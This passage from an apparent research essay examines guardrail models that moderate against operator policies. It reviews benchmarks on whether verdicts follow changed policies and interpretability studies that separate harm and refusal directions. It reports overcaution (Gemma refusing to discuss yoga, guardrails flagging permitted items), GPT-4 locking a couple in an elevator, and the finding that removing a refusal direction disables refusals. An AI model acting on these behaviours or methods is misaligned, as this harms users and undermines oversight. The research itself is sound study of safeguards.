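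The third draft is longer: "Remove posts that tell readers to start, stop or change the dose of a drug on list A, tell them not to get help for a symptom on list B, or report that someone felt better after stopping a drug on list C. Allow advice that repeats a warning on a drug's official label." If insulin is on list C and chest pain is on list B, this draft catches the insulin and chest pain posts and allows the pregnancy post. It also catches the parent's post about genetic diabetes and still misses the post about bleach.

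| Post | What the operator wants | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Remove | Unclear | Remove | Remove |
| Pregnancy | Keep | Keep | Remove (wrong) | Keep |
| Chest pain | Remove | Remove | Keep (wrong) | Remove |
| Insulin | Remove | Keep (wrong) | Keep (wrong) | Remove |
| Genetic diabetes | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove (wrong) |
| Bleach | Remove | Remove | Keep (wrong) | Keep (wrong) |

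Draft 1 makes the fewest clear mistakes on these posts, but only if the guardrail judges harm as the operator would. Draft 3 does much better than draft 2 because it is more detailed, which supports the view that detail and timing are separate. Most of the judgment draft 3 still requires falls to whoever writes its three lists and decides in advance which drugs and symptoms matter. The operator can read and change these lists. The guardrail still has to judge whether a loosely worded post "repeats" a warning.

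The operator could write a fourth draft that bans advice to swallow or gargle household chemicals and makes an exception for changes that a doctor ordered. People who wanted others to quit insulin could then exploit the exception by starting their posts with "My doctor told me to."

A single rewrite can change even more than this. The built-in Medicine category in *YuFeng-XGuard* is largely a standard. A custom rule limits it to buying drugs through unofficial channels, and under that rule all six posts would be safe.

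### What guardrail makers tell operators to write

Guardrail makers mostly want rules, as the warnings from OpenAI and in *YuFeng-XGuard* about unclear policies suggest.

Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that platforms had the same preference long before they used language models. A large platform needs hundreds or thousands of reviewers to reach the same verdict, so it gives frontline reviewers little discretion. It writes policies as "black and white codes", which grow longer as it tries to cover every exception. These codes often specify when reviewers should pass an item to someone with more time and authority. The researchers trained CoPE on policies meant to be unambiguous, so its accuracy on those policies doesn't show how well it would apply a standard.

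OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for "highly nuanced" subjects, where precise rules are hardest to write. The training method behind it rewarded agreement with human experts, so the model may fill gaps in a policy the way those experts would have. That could work well if the experts shared the operator's aims, but the operator never met them and can't read their reasons.

Precise wording in one part of a policy can also make it easy to miss a standard in another. Alibaba's custom rule about collarbones sets a limit on adjectives, but it also requires an "intimate or suggestive context". An operator could correct the model's faulty count of adjectives but would still have to trust its judgment of what is suggestive.

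Writing rules for a machine can also change a community's rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that volunteer moderators give their guidelines meaning by discussing hard cases and hearing appeals. If a model takes over that work, moderators may reword guidelines to avoid its mistakes, until the rules contain only what the model can apply. For example, a forum might replace "mutual respect is essential" with a list of banned insults and lose the part of the standard its members cared about most.

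### How models fill gaps in written principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model supplying content missing from its rules. The researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. The model had learned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the elevator for their own safety. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm. The laws hadn't changed, and they didn't specify how to weigh infection against imprisonment.

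The researchers then tested 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of the conversations.

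Some of this disagreement probably comes from applying principles to replies where they are irrelevant. For example, a reply about fixing a spreadsheet indicates no desire about humanity, and a model could treat that as a violation or as no problem. Most guardrail policies ban particular things, so this would happen less often with them. The models were also fairly small and are now old.

He and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the disagreement. First, they told every model to interpret a principle by the same method, such as sticking closely to its wording or following its purpose. This usually helped, though the best method varied from one principle to another. Without such instructions, the models tended to read principles broadly, but most read a few narrowly, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism. An operator that relies on a model's default may therefore get Fuller's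 approach for one rule and something closer to Schauer's for another.

The second way was to reword the principles. A small model proposed new wordings, and another model judged conversations under each one using twelve methods of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original principle | Reworded principle | Average entropy |
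|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 to 0.027 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 to 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But read literally, the new torture principle imposes a different duty. A cake recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, although it doesn't promote it either. Verdicts became almost unanimous after the second revision, even though it is no more factual than the original. The twelve methods can therefore agree on verdicts under a principle that is still vague, especially when the same model applies them all. An operator that uses agreement to test its wording could end up with a consistent policy that it didn't intend.

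Written principles can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in noting that principles have weight, whereas rules either apply or don't. In one example, a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating asks a chatbot for help. The reply might list depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes, send the user to a doctor, or offer reassurance. Accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety are all reasonable principles, but the best reply depends on how someone ranks them.

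To see how often such choices arise, the researchers took pairs of chatbot replies from two public datasets and had GPT-4o judge which reply better fitted each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either favored the same reply or favored neither. When the principles agreed on a reply, human labelers chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

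Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the labelers hadn't worked from this list of 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the replies. Their comparison of priorities is more useful. In the first dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each ranked about 36% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labelers. If a policy gives a model several aims without ranking them, the model may rank them differently from the people whose judgment the operator wants it to follow.

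These disagreements don't always mean that a model has made a mistake. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a philosophical paper, argues that general principles don't determine how they should be applied, though some applications are still better than others. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when two models reached different decisions under the social network Bluesky's policy, they tended to cite different parts of it. People who compared the decisions agreed only modestly about which was better (kappa 0.27). The disagreement may therefore come from gaps in the policy, which a better model wouldn't fix.

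Past decisions can fill some of the gaps in a standard, as precedents do in law. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), giving a moderation model called Jev similar past cases raised its score for reaching the exact outcome by 5.2 to 22.2 points in three tests. An operator could keep a standard and attach a file of decided cases, so that some of the policy is settled before the act instead of after it. The file would also carry over the preferences of whoever decided those cases.

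### Could cheap prediction end the distinction?

In the 2017 article *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between the two. Lawmakers would set a general goal, and machines would translate it into a precise command for each situation, which they called a microdirective. For example, a law might require safe driving, and a car's dashboard would show the driver a speed limit suited to the road and current weather. Drivers would know exactly what the law required, as they would under a rule, and the requirement would suit the circumstances, as it would under a standard.

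*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) recommends standards over rules for directing AI systems. It argues that rules fail too easily in complicated situations, and that AI reverses the usual difference in effort between the two because a model can learn what a standard means from existing examples.

Both arguments work best when a machine can predict something that people already agree on. Casey and Niblett's lawmakers still have to choose the goal, and "safe driving" doesn't specify how many minutes of delay are acceptable to prevent one injury. Someone has to set that number before the dashboard can show a speed. The forum's operator likewise has to decide how much risk counts as "dangerous".

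Predicting past decisions doesn't avoid this choice, since the people who made them may have disagreed or changed their minds. Neumann and colleagues object that a model can only reflect past decisions, while a community's norms continue to develop. The model would need new cases decided by people, who would still have to apply the standard themselves.

Casey and Niblett also assume that people receive the command before they act. Most guardrails classify a message only after someone has submitted it. A forum could let members check a draft first, which would make its standard about as predictable as a rule. But people could then test one wording after another until something harmful passed.

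### The same policy written both ways

The closest existing experiment comes from law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had earlier given to 61 U.S. federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to choose which state's law applied.

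Half of the versions used a rule, under which judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half used a standard, under which they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The intended answer under the standard was the state where both friends lived. The versions also varied in where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

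GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. If every version of the case counts equally, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the rule and 45% under the standard, although one of the two analyses didn't find this difference statistically significant. The judges also avoided the Kansas limit on compensation more often than the law seemed to allow, especially under the standard. They may have thought it unjust to cut an injured woman's compensation and found it easier to avoid when the law was vague.

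Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, so this result may not be the clear win for the model that it appears to be. The legal materials also listed where the injury and the careless driving occurred as factors for judges to consider. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends had rented the car there and the woman had been treated there. If that was a legitimate choice, GPT-5 had turned the standard into a rule, "apply the law of their shared home state," and followed it without exception. An operator might like the consistency, but the model would be applying a rule that the operator never wrote.

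Agreement under one version of the policy isn't enough. GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer every time under the standard and never under the rule, probably because it always chose the state where both people lived. A test that used only the standard would have given it a perfect score.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of wording, because the rule and the standard were different laws that pointed to different states. In a better test for guardrails, one operator's staff would write two versions of a policy with the same aim: a standard, like "dangerous medical advice", and a rule, like the third draft. Trained reviewers and several current models would judge the same posts, with each reviewer seeing only one version of the policy. The posts should include cases where wording and purpose conflict, like the pregnancy warning and the bleach. The operator would also give its own verdicts,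 so that the researchers could tell when the reviewers and models agreed on a verdict it didn't want.

The researchers should measure agreement among reviewers, among models, and between the two groups. If all three were high under the rule and lower under the standard, that would support the view that applying a rule is mostly fact-finding, while applying a standard also involves deciding part of the policy. If models agreed with one another under the standard but not with reviewers, they would probably be adding a norm of their own. If the reviewers also disagreed among themselves, the operator would have to decide what the standard meant before anyone could call the guardrail wrong.

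Models might also match reviewers as closely under the standard as under the rule. Operators could then safely write standards for guardrails that had learned to judge as their reviewers do, which would help anyone who finds precise rules hard to write. But this result would count against the separation claim, because the guardrail would be supplying part of the policy.

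## Do guardrail models change their verdicts when the policy changes?

The lisinopril post violates the hospital forum's guidelines but not the marketplace's policy. Since the post is the same in both cases, a guardrail can reliably get both verdicts right only by using the policy it is given. If it flags the post both times, its correct verdict for the hospital forum may have come from a built-in tendency to flag medical advice that happened to match the forum's rule.

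A guardrail whose verdicts reliably change when the operator edits the policy satisfies only the weakest form of the claim that detecting harm can be separated from deciding what is forbidden.

### Scoring a change of verdict

PolicyShiftBench, the test set in *PolicyShiftGuard*, contains 2,000 cases built from 265 images. In each case, the guardrail has to decide whether an image breaks any of the seven policies in force. All but three of the images should pass in some cases and fail in others.

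The researchers measure adaptation with a Policy Shift Score. They group the cases by image and by the risk category under test, then list every pair of cases in a group that have opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts as a success only if the guardrail gets both verdicts right. The score for a group is

successful pairs / all pairs with opposite correct verdicts

and the final score is the average over all groups, written here as a percentage.

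For example, suppose a photo of a lisinopril bottle is judged under five policies. Two block it and three allow it, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. A guardrail whose only mistake is blocking the photo under one of the three permissive policies succeeds on four of the six pairs and scores 67. A guardrail that always blocks the photo has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.57, but its shift score is 0.

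Guessing does slightly better than always giving the same answer. A guardrail that ignores the policy and blocks an image with probability *q* gets both verdicts in a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. A score well above 25% is therefore good evidence that the guardrail uses the policy.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
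| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized image guardrail, had accuracy close to chance and almost never got both sides of a pair right. Its F1 was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, but about half of the cases are violations, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67. All six specialized guardrails tested had shift scores below 11. They may still recognize nudity or violence well, but that doesn't help much when the policy determines whether the nudity is allowed.

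GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were the newest general models in the comparison. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

### Teaching a small model to follow the policy

The researchers built PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with a shift score of only 4.8. They first trained it on 3,000 cases with the order and labels of the policies shuffled, so it couldn't learn shortcuts such as "the third policy is always about drugs". Then they trained it on 1,908 matched pairs, each with one image, one policy that blocks it and one that allows it.

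For each pair, the model computes a score *s* for the answer "violation" under each policy. Part of the training penalty is

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)]),

where *m* is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy gets a score at least *m* higher than the allowing one. Since the image is the same, the model can reduce this penalty only by responding to the policy.

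When the researchers trained on the matched pairs without this comparison, the model's F1 fell from 72.9 before this second stage to 59.2. With the comparison, it rose to 76.9. Since the same base model could follow many of these policies after suitable training, its original failure wasn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

### Policies that the model had not seen

Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies from PolicyShiftGuard-7B's training, and the other half uses 12 new ones. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the training policies to 69.9% on the new ones, and its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters fell further, from 86.6% accuracy to 61.1%, and its shift score dropped from 79.0 to 50.5. People were 88% accurate on the training policies and 90% accurate on the new ones, so the new policies don't seem to be harder to understand.

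A single policy caused much of the larger model's drop in accuracy. The policy is for a bank's identity checks and blocks any image without an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got only 15.3% of these cases right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The published percentages imply that 150 of the 1,000 cases with new policies tested this one. Without them, the model's accuracy on new policies would be about 80%.

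Its shift score fell from 73.8 to 70.4, a much smaller drop than in its accuracy, probably because the bank's policy provides few pairs with opposite verdicts. Another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, passes almost every image and got just 1.3% of the bank cases right, which means nearly all of those cases should be blocked.

All the privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training block an image for containing something, such as a face or a license plate. The model may have learned to look for risky features and then check whether the policy forbids them. This works for most policies, but not for one that blocks images that lack a feature. Training on changing policies can therefore stop a model from relying on a fixed list of harms but leave it assuming that every policy forbids the presence of something.

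### Adding a rule and redrawing a category

*YuFeng-XGuard* reports separate tests of an online shop's new rules about banned goods and of widened or narrowed versions of the guardrail's own categories.

| Model | New rules: precision | New rules: recall | New rules: F1 | Redrawn categories: precision | Redrawn categories: recall | Redrawn categories: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
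| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

With new rules, YuFeng-XGuard missed 16% of violations but raised almost no false alarms. With redrawn categories, it missed fewer violations, but 35% of its flags were wrong. The developers don't report what share of the texts in this second test were violations. If half were, YuFeng-XGuard flagged about 48% of the acceptable texts, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 88%.

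A built-in boundary would cause false alarms like these. A model that still applied the meaning of "Medicine" it learned in training would flag the lisinopril post even after an operator narrowed the category to buying drugs through unofficial channels. A new category for banned goods would not have this problem, because the model would have no earlier definition of it.

However, YuFeng-XGuard's own categories can't be the only cause, because Qwen3-32B had nearly the same precision, 0.64, without YuFeng-XGuard's training. General models also learn what people usually mean by pornography or terrorism, so they may have their own boundaries for these categories. The redrawn rules might also have been harder to interpret than the shop's rules.

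The developers report only combined figures for narrowed and widened categories. Separate figures would help explain the low precision, because a model that kept to its old boundaries would raise false alarms when a category narrowed and miss violations when one widened.

### How strongly the default verdict pulls

*SingGuard*, from June 2026, reports results for newly banned and newly allowed items separately. To train the guardrail, its developers widened or narrowed an existing rule, added an exemption, or changed the evidence it required, then relabeled items under the changed rule. As in YuFeng-XGuard's training, the new label could match or reverse the original. They also presented the policy sometimes in full and sometimes as only a summary or a few titles, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar wording.

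The developers then used reinforcement learning, mostly on examples with changing rules. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" before it reasons, and the developers worried that its reasoning would just justify that first word, so they excluded the word from the reinforcement learning update and rewarded the final answer. In tests with changed rules, accuracy was 0.72 when the model answered immediately and 0.74 when it reasoned through the rules.

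The test has 2,000 cases. Half of the items are harmful under the default rules and half are harmless. In each half, the active policy forbids 500 items and allows the other 500. SingGuard's accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. A guardrail that always gave the default verdict would score 0.50, because that verdict is correct in half of the cases.

The next table shows a useful pattern that is not visible in the average. It converts the published accuracies into the share of items each model flagged, assuming that every wrong answer was a wrong verdict.

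| Model | Item under the default rules | Flagged when the active policy forbids it | Flagged when the active policy allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmful | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmless | 38% | 6% |
| SingGuard | Harmful | 76% | 28% |
| SingGuard | Harmless | 57% | 8% |

SingGuard flagged items about 48 percentage points more often when the active policy forbade them, whether or not they were harmful by default. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference was only 26 to 32 points.

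But SingGuard also flagged default-harmful items about 19 points more often than default-harmless ones with the same correct verdict. The gap for Qwen3-VL-8B was 14 to 21 points, so SingGuard's training doesn't seem to have reduced the influence of the default. The training didn't help with newly allowed items, of which SingGuard passed 72% and Qwen3-VL-8B passed 74%, but it raised the share of newly banned items flagged from 38% to 57%.

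The default may not explain the whole gap, because the new rules also differ between the groups. A rule that covers an obviously harmful item may be easier to apply than one that bans something ordinary.

*SafeEditBench*, the test set in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, uses more extreme policies. It contains 62 pairs of images, each consisting of a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labeled every image under five policies that range from permissive to strict. None of the images violates the most permissive policy, while 59% violate the strictest, which forbids even images of kissing.

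Under the most permissive policy, a guardrail should pass every image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 47% of them. QwenGuard-7B, a guardrail trained on one set of nine harm categories, passed 16%, and the general model GLM-4V-9B passed none. Llama Guard passed them all, but it also missed every violation under the strictest policy.

Under the strictest policy, a guardrail that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 74. None of the models in the main comparison reached that, and the closest was GLM-4V-9B, which had flagged everything under the permissive policy. These models mostly seem equally strict whatever the policy. The researchers suggest that the models' "inherent safety priors" conflict with the policies.

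The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, where every training label was "safe", it called every image safe under all five policies. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised its F1 under that policy from 70 to 84, but lowered its accuracy under the most permissive one from 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning usually changed the results less. Even the researchers' best guardrail averaged 49.4 across the five policies, barely above the original model's 48.7.

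### Trouble reading the policy

A guardrail can also fail because it reads the policy poorly. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on 543 conversations between users and chatbots, with policies of up to 91 rules. Each conversation has its own policy, so the test doesn't show whether a guardrail would change its verdict on the same conversation under a different policy. But many rules in the dataset concern business rather than harm, such as "Do not give discounts", so a guardrail that detects only the usual harms should still do badly.

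Several did. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1 and WildGuard 20.9, compared with 70.1 for the general model GPT-4o-mini and 73.1 for DynaGuard-8B, which the researchers trained to follow written policies. These models are now old, but the researchers' training experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, is still informative:

| Training data | F1 on a standard safety test | F1 on written policies |
|---|---|---|
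| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Written policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Training the model to detect harm did little to help it follow other policies, but training it to follow policies also helped it detect harm, even though the training data contained no list of harms. The score of 75.4 may be somewhat inflated because the training and test conversations came from the same research team, though the two sets used different rules.

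The effect of policy length is better evidence that models have trouble reading policies. Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. They gave GPT-4o one rule at a time when using it to label the training conversations, because general models judge single rules best. An operator with a long policy might get better verdicts by doing the same, but would have to pay for many more checks.

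Reasoning often helps models apply a changed policy. It raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B on redrawn categories from 0.07 to 0.71, and the shift score of Qwen3.5-35B on PolicyShiftBench from 18.6 to 29.8. Reasoning may have helped the models understand the policy, or it may have helped them override their default verdicts.

Reasoning does not always help either. GuardReasoner-8B, which learned to reason from safety examples, had an F1 of 51.1 on Hoover and colleagues' test when it answered immediately and 22.0 when it reasoned first. Its reasoning may have led it to judge whether the conversation was harmful rather than whether it broke the policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, a version of the 7B model trained to reason before answering had an F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answers directly.

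Safety training can make a model worse at following instructions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* gives an example in which a user shows QwenGuard a street, asks how many cars are approaching, and tells it to reply with only the letter of the correct option. QwenGuard writes a safety assessment instead. It averaged 36 on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers trained another model on the same safety data with reinforcement learning, and its average stayed at 57. The same training may therefore cause both a fixed sense of harm and trouble following instructions.

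### Are the policies just ambiguous?

Ambiguous wording can't explain most of the failures on PolicyShiftBench or on Hoover and colleagues' test, because it would have misled people too. On PolicyShiftBench, GuardReasoner-VL-3B got 48% of the cases wrong, and people were wrong far less often. On a sample of 25 conversations from Hoover and colleagues' test, the human annotators agreed with one another every time and with the official label on 96%.

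Ambiguity in the policy could matter more in SafeEditBench. Its most permissive policy allows all speech except where it crosses the boundaries of other policies, such as those on incitement to violence. A guardrail that blocks a violent image under this policy might be applying that exception. The paper doesn't report how often its annotators agreed, so we can't tell how many of the models' errors were reasonable readings of the policy. YuFeng-XGuard's test of redrawn categories has the same problem because it includes no human results for comparison.

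The results from SingGuard are the best evidence for a fixed sense of harm. When the active policy allowed both harmful and harmless items, SingGuard wrongly flagged 28% of the harmful ones and 8% of the harmless ones. If the only problem were that it read policies badly, the two rates should be about the same. The effect of policy length, however, suggests poor reading, because a longer policy doesn't change how harmful the conversation is.

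An experiment could separate the two causes more clearly. Researchers could write policies that ban or allow umbrellas, then change only the word "umbrellas" to "knives". A guardrail that misreads policies should do about equally badly with both objects. One with a fixed sense of harm should mostly fail by passing banned umbrellas and blocking permitted knives. People should judge the same images to check that the policies are clear.

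### Rules are easier to test than standards

Programs compute PolicyShiftBench's correct verdicts, so each of its policies has to be a rule that a program can apply. Other researchers also favored clear rules. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their training collection by hand and tried to make their test cases unambiguous. SingGuard's developers used several models to check whether each item fell inside or outside a proposed rule. Favoring clear rules makes the correct answers more reliable, but it leaves out policies that require the guardrail to make a judgment.

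A high score on these tests therefore shows that a guardrail can follow explicit rules, but gives little evidence of whether it could apply "No dangerous medical advice" as a particular operator would. A pain clinic and a school might both adopt that wording but want opposite verdicts on a post about doubling a dose of ibuprofen. A guardrail that received only the policy and the post couldn't reliably satisfy both, because its input would be the same in each case.

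SafeEditBench comes closest to testing standards. One of its policies forbids content that is "counterproductive to social morale and spiritual well-being", and people decided which images broke it. To test standards properly, researchers could keep the policy's wording fixed and change the operator. Each operator would judge a set of new items and supply some of its past decisions, and the guardrail would have to infer from the past decisions what that operator meant. If the guardrail's verdicts on the new items changed correctly from one operator to another, it would be following each operator's judgment and not just a default reading of the words.

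## Do language models represent harm apart from refusal?

A guardrail's verdicts alone can't show whether it describes a post before applying the policy, so we also need to look inside the model. The closest research, which is on chatbots rather than guardrails, studies whether the internal signal that tracks how harmful a request is differs from the one that makes the chatbot refuse.

### Directions and steering

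A language model processes tokens in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. A direction is a list of the same length that specifies one way to change the activations.

To find a direction for harm, researchers can average the activations over two sets of requests and subtract:

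direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the direction would be their difference, (4, 0). The further a new request's activations lie along that direction, the more they resemble the harmful requests' activations.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding (4, 0) to activations of (1, 3) gives (5, 3). Researchers then check whether the model's answer changes, which tests whether the direction affects the behavior or only accompanies it. To compare two directions, they use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

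### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and from the differences chose the direction that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

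Describing refusal as a single direction turned out to be a simplification. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found a dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, along with several smaller ones.

It was also unclear whether the direction represented harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues had found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so comparing refused requests with answered ones would give similar results. In the yoga reply, the model even gave danger as its reason for refusing, so steering might have changed its assessment of yoga as well as its willingness to answer.

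### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used models' mistakes to distinguish how they represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. Chat software adds a short fixed text after each user's message to mark where the reply should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the added text. The model has processed the entire request by both points.

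At each point, they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster resembled the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
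| Harmless request that the model refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The first column seems to track harm, and the second seems to track refusal. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers' online summary, gives another possible explanation for the second column. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The clusters at the end of the prompt would then still reflect the model's judgment of harm, even though that judgment was wrong.

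Zhao and colleagues therefore tried steering. They computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers then followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. Their slides give two examples.

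| Request | Normal answer | After steering with the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The change to "Certainly" in the cake example is good evidence that the harm direction doesn't just push the model toward refusing, because models use "Certainly" when they agree to help.

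The refusal column is harder to interpret. After steering, the model answered "No" when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, probably because the refusal direction made the word "No" more likely, not because the model's assessment of the bomb had changed. If so, the answer for the cake would have stayed at "No" even if the model's assessment of the cake had changed. A better test would use neutral answers such as "A" and "B" and swap their meanings half the time.

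In this experiment the researchers counted "No" answers as refusals, whereas in others they had counted replies with phrases such as "Sorry". A reader of the online summary pointed out that answering "No" isn't declining to answer, so the refusal direction had arguably failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its effect, which is to bring out words that the model learned to use in refusals, and that the meaning of those words depends on the context. They agreed that it was an open question whether models also have a broader concept of declining. Without the instruction to choose between two words, they expected a mixture of real refusals and answers like "No".

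### Harm directions differ by category

The summary also reports that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This is plausible, since a chatbot has many reasons to refuse but few ways to do it.

Maruyama and Pace (2026) found a similar pattern for harm in the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*. They computed directions for seven categories of harm at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, and the categories never converged on one direction. Violence, financial crime and drug abuse had fairly similar directions, and privacy was the clearest exception.

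If harm has no single direction, a general "harm direction" depends on which examples went into it. Suppose a share w₁ of the harmful examples comes from category 1, whose own direction is d₁, and so on, with one set of harmless examples throughout. The general direction is then

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

If 90% of the examples used to find a harm direction involve violence and 10% involve privacy, the direction will point mostly toward violence, and a post revealing someone's home address might score low. Whoever collects the examples therefore sets the weights on different harms, perhaps without noticing. *SafetyAnalyst* lets operators see and change these weights.

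### How well the finding has held up

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison on 15 models. For each pair of models, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered, and checked whether each model's harm score was higher on the requests it had refused. Their measure is 0 if the scores don't follow the models' own decisions. It was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. It reached 0.45 when they replaced the harm score with the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

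So the score at the end of the instruction is nearly independent of what each model does next. But Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to refuse shared by all the models would also pass this test. If developers trained the models to refuse much the same things, the harm score could reflect that common policy.

Other studies also separate harm from refusal, by layer as well as by token. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports the same general structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found the harm signal in the middle layers and the change that accompanies refusal mostly in later ones. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models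 can represent harm in languages with little training data and still fail to act on it.

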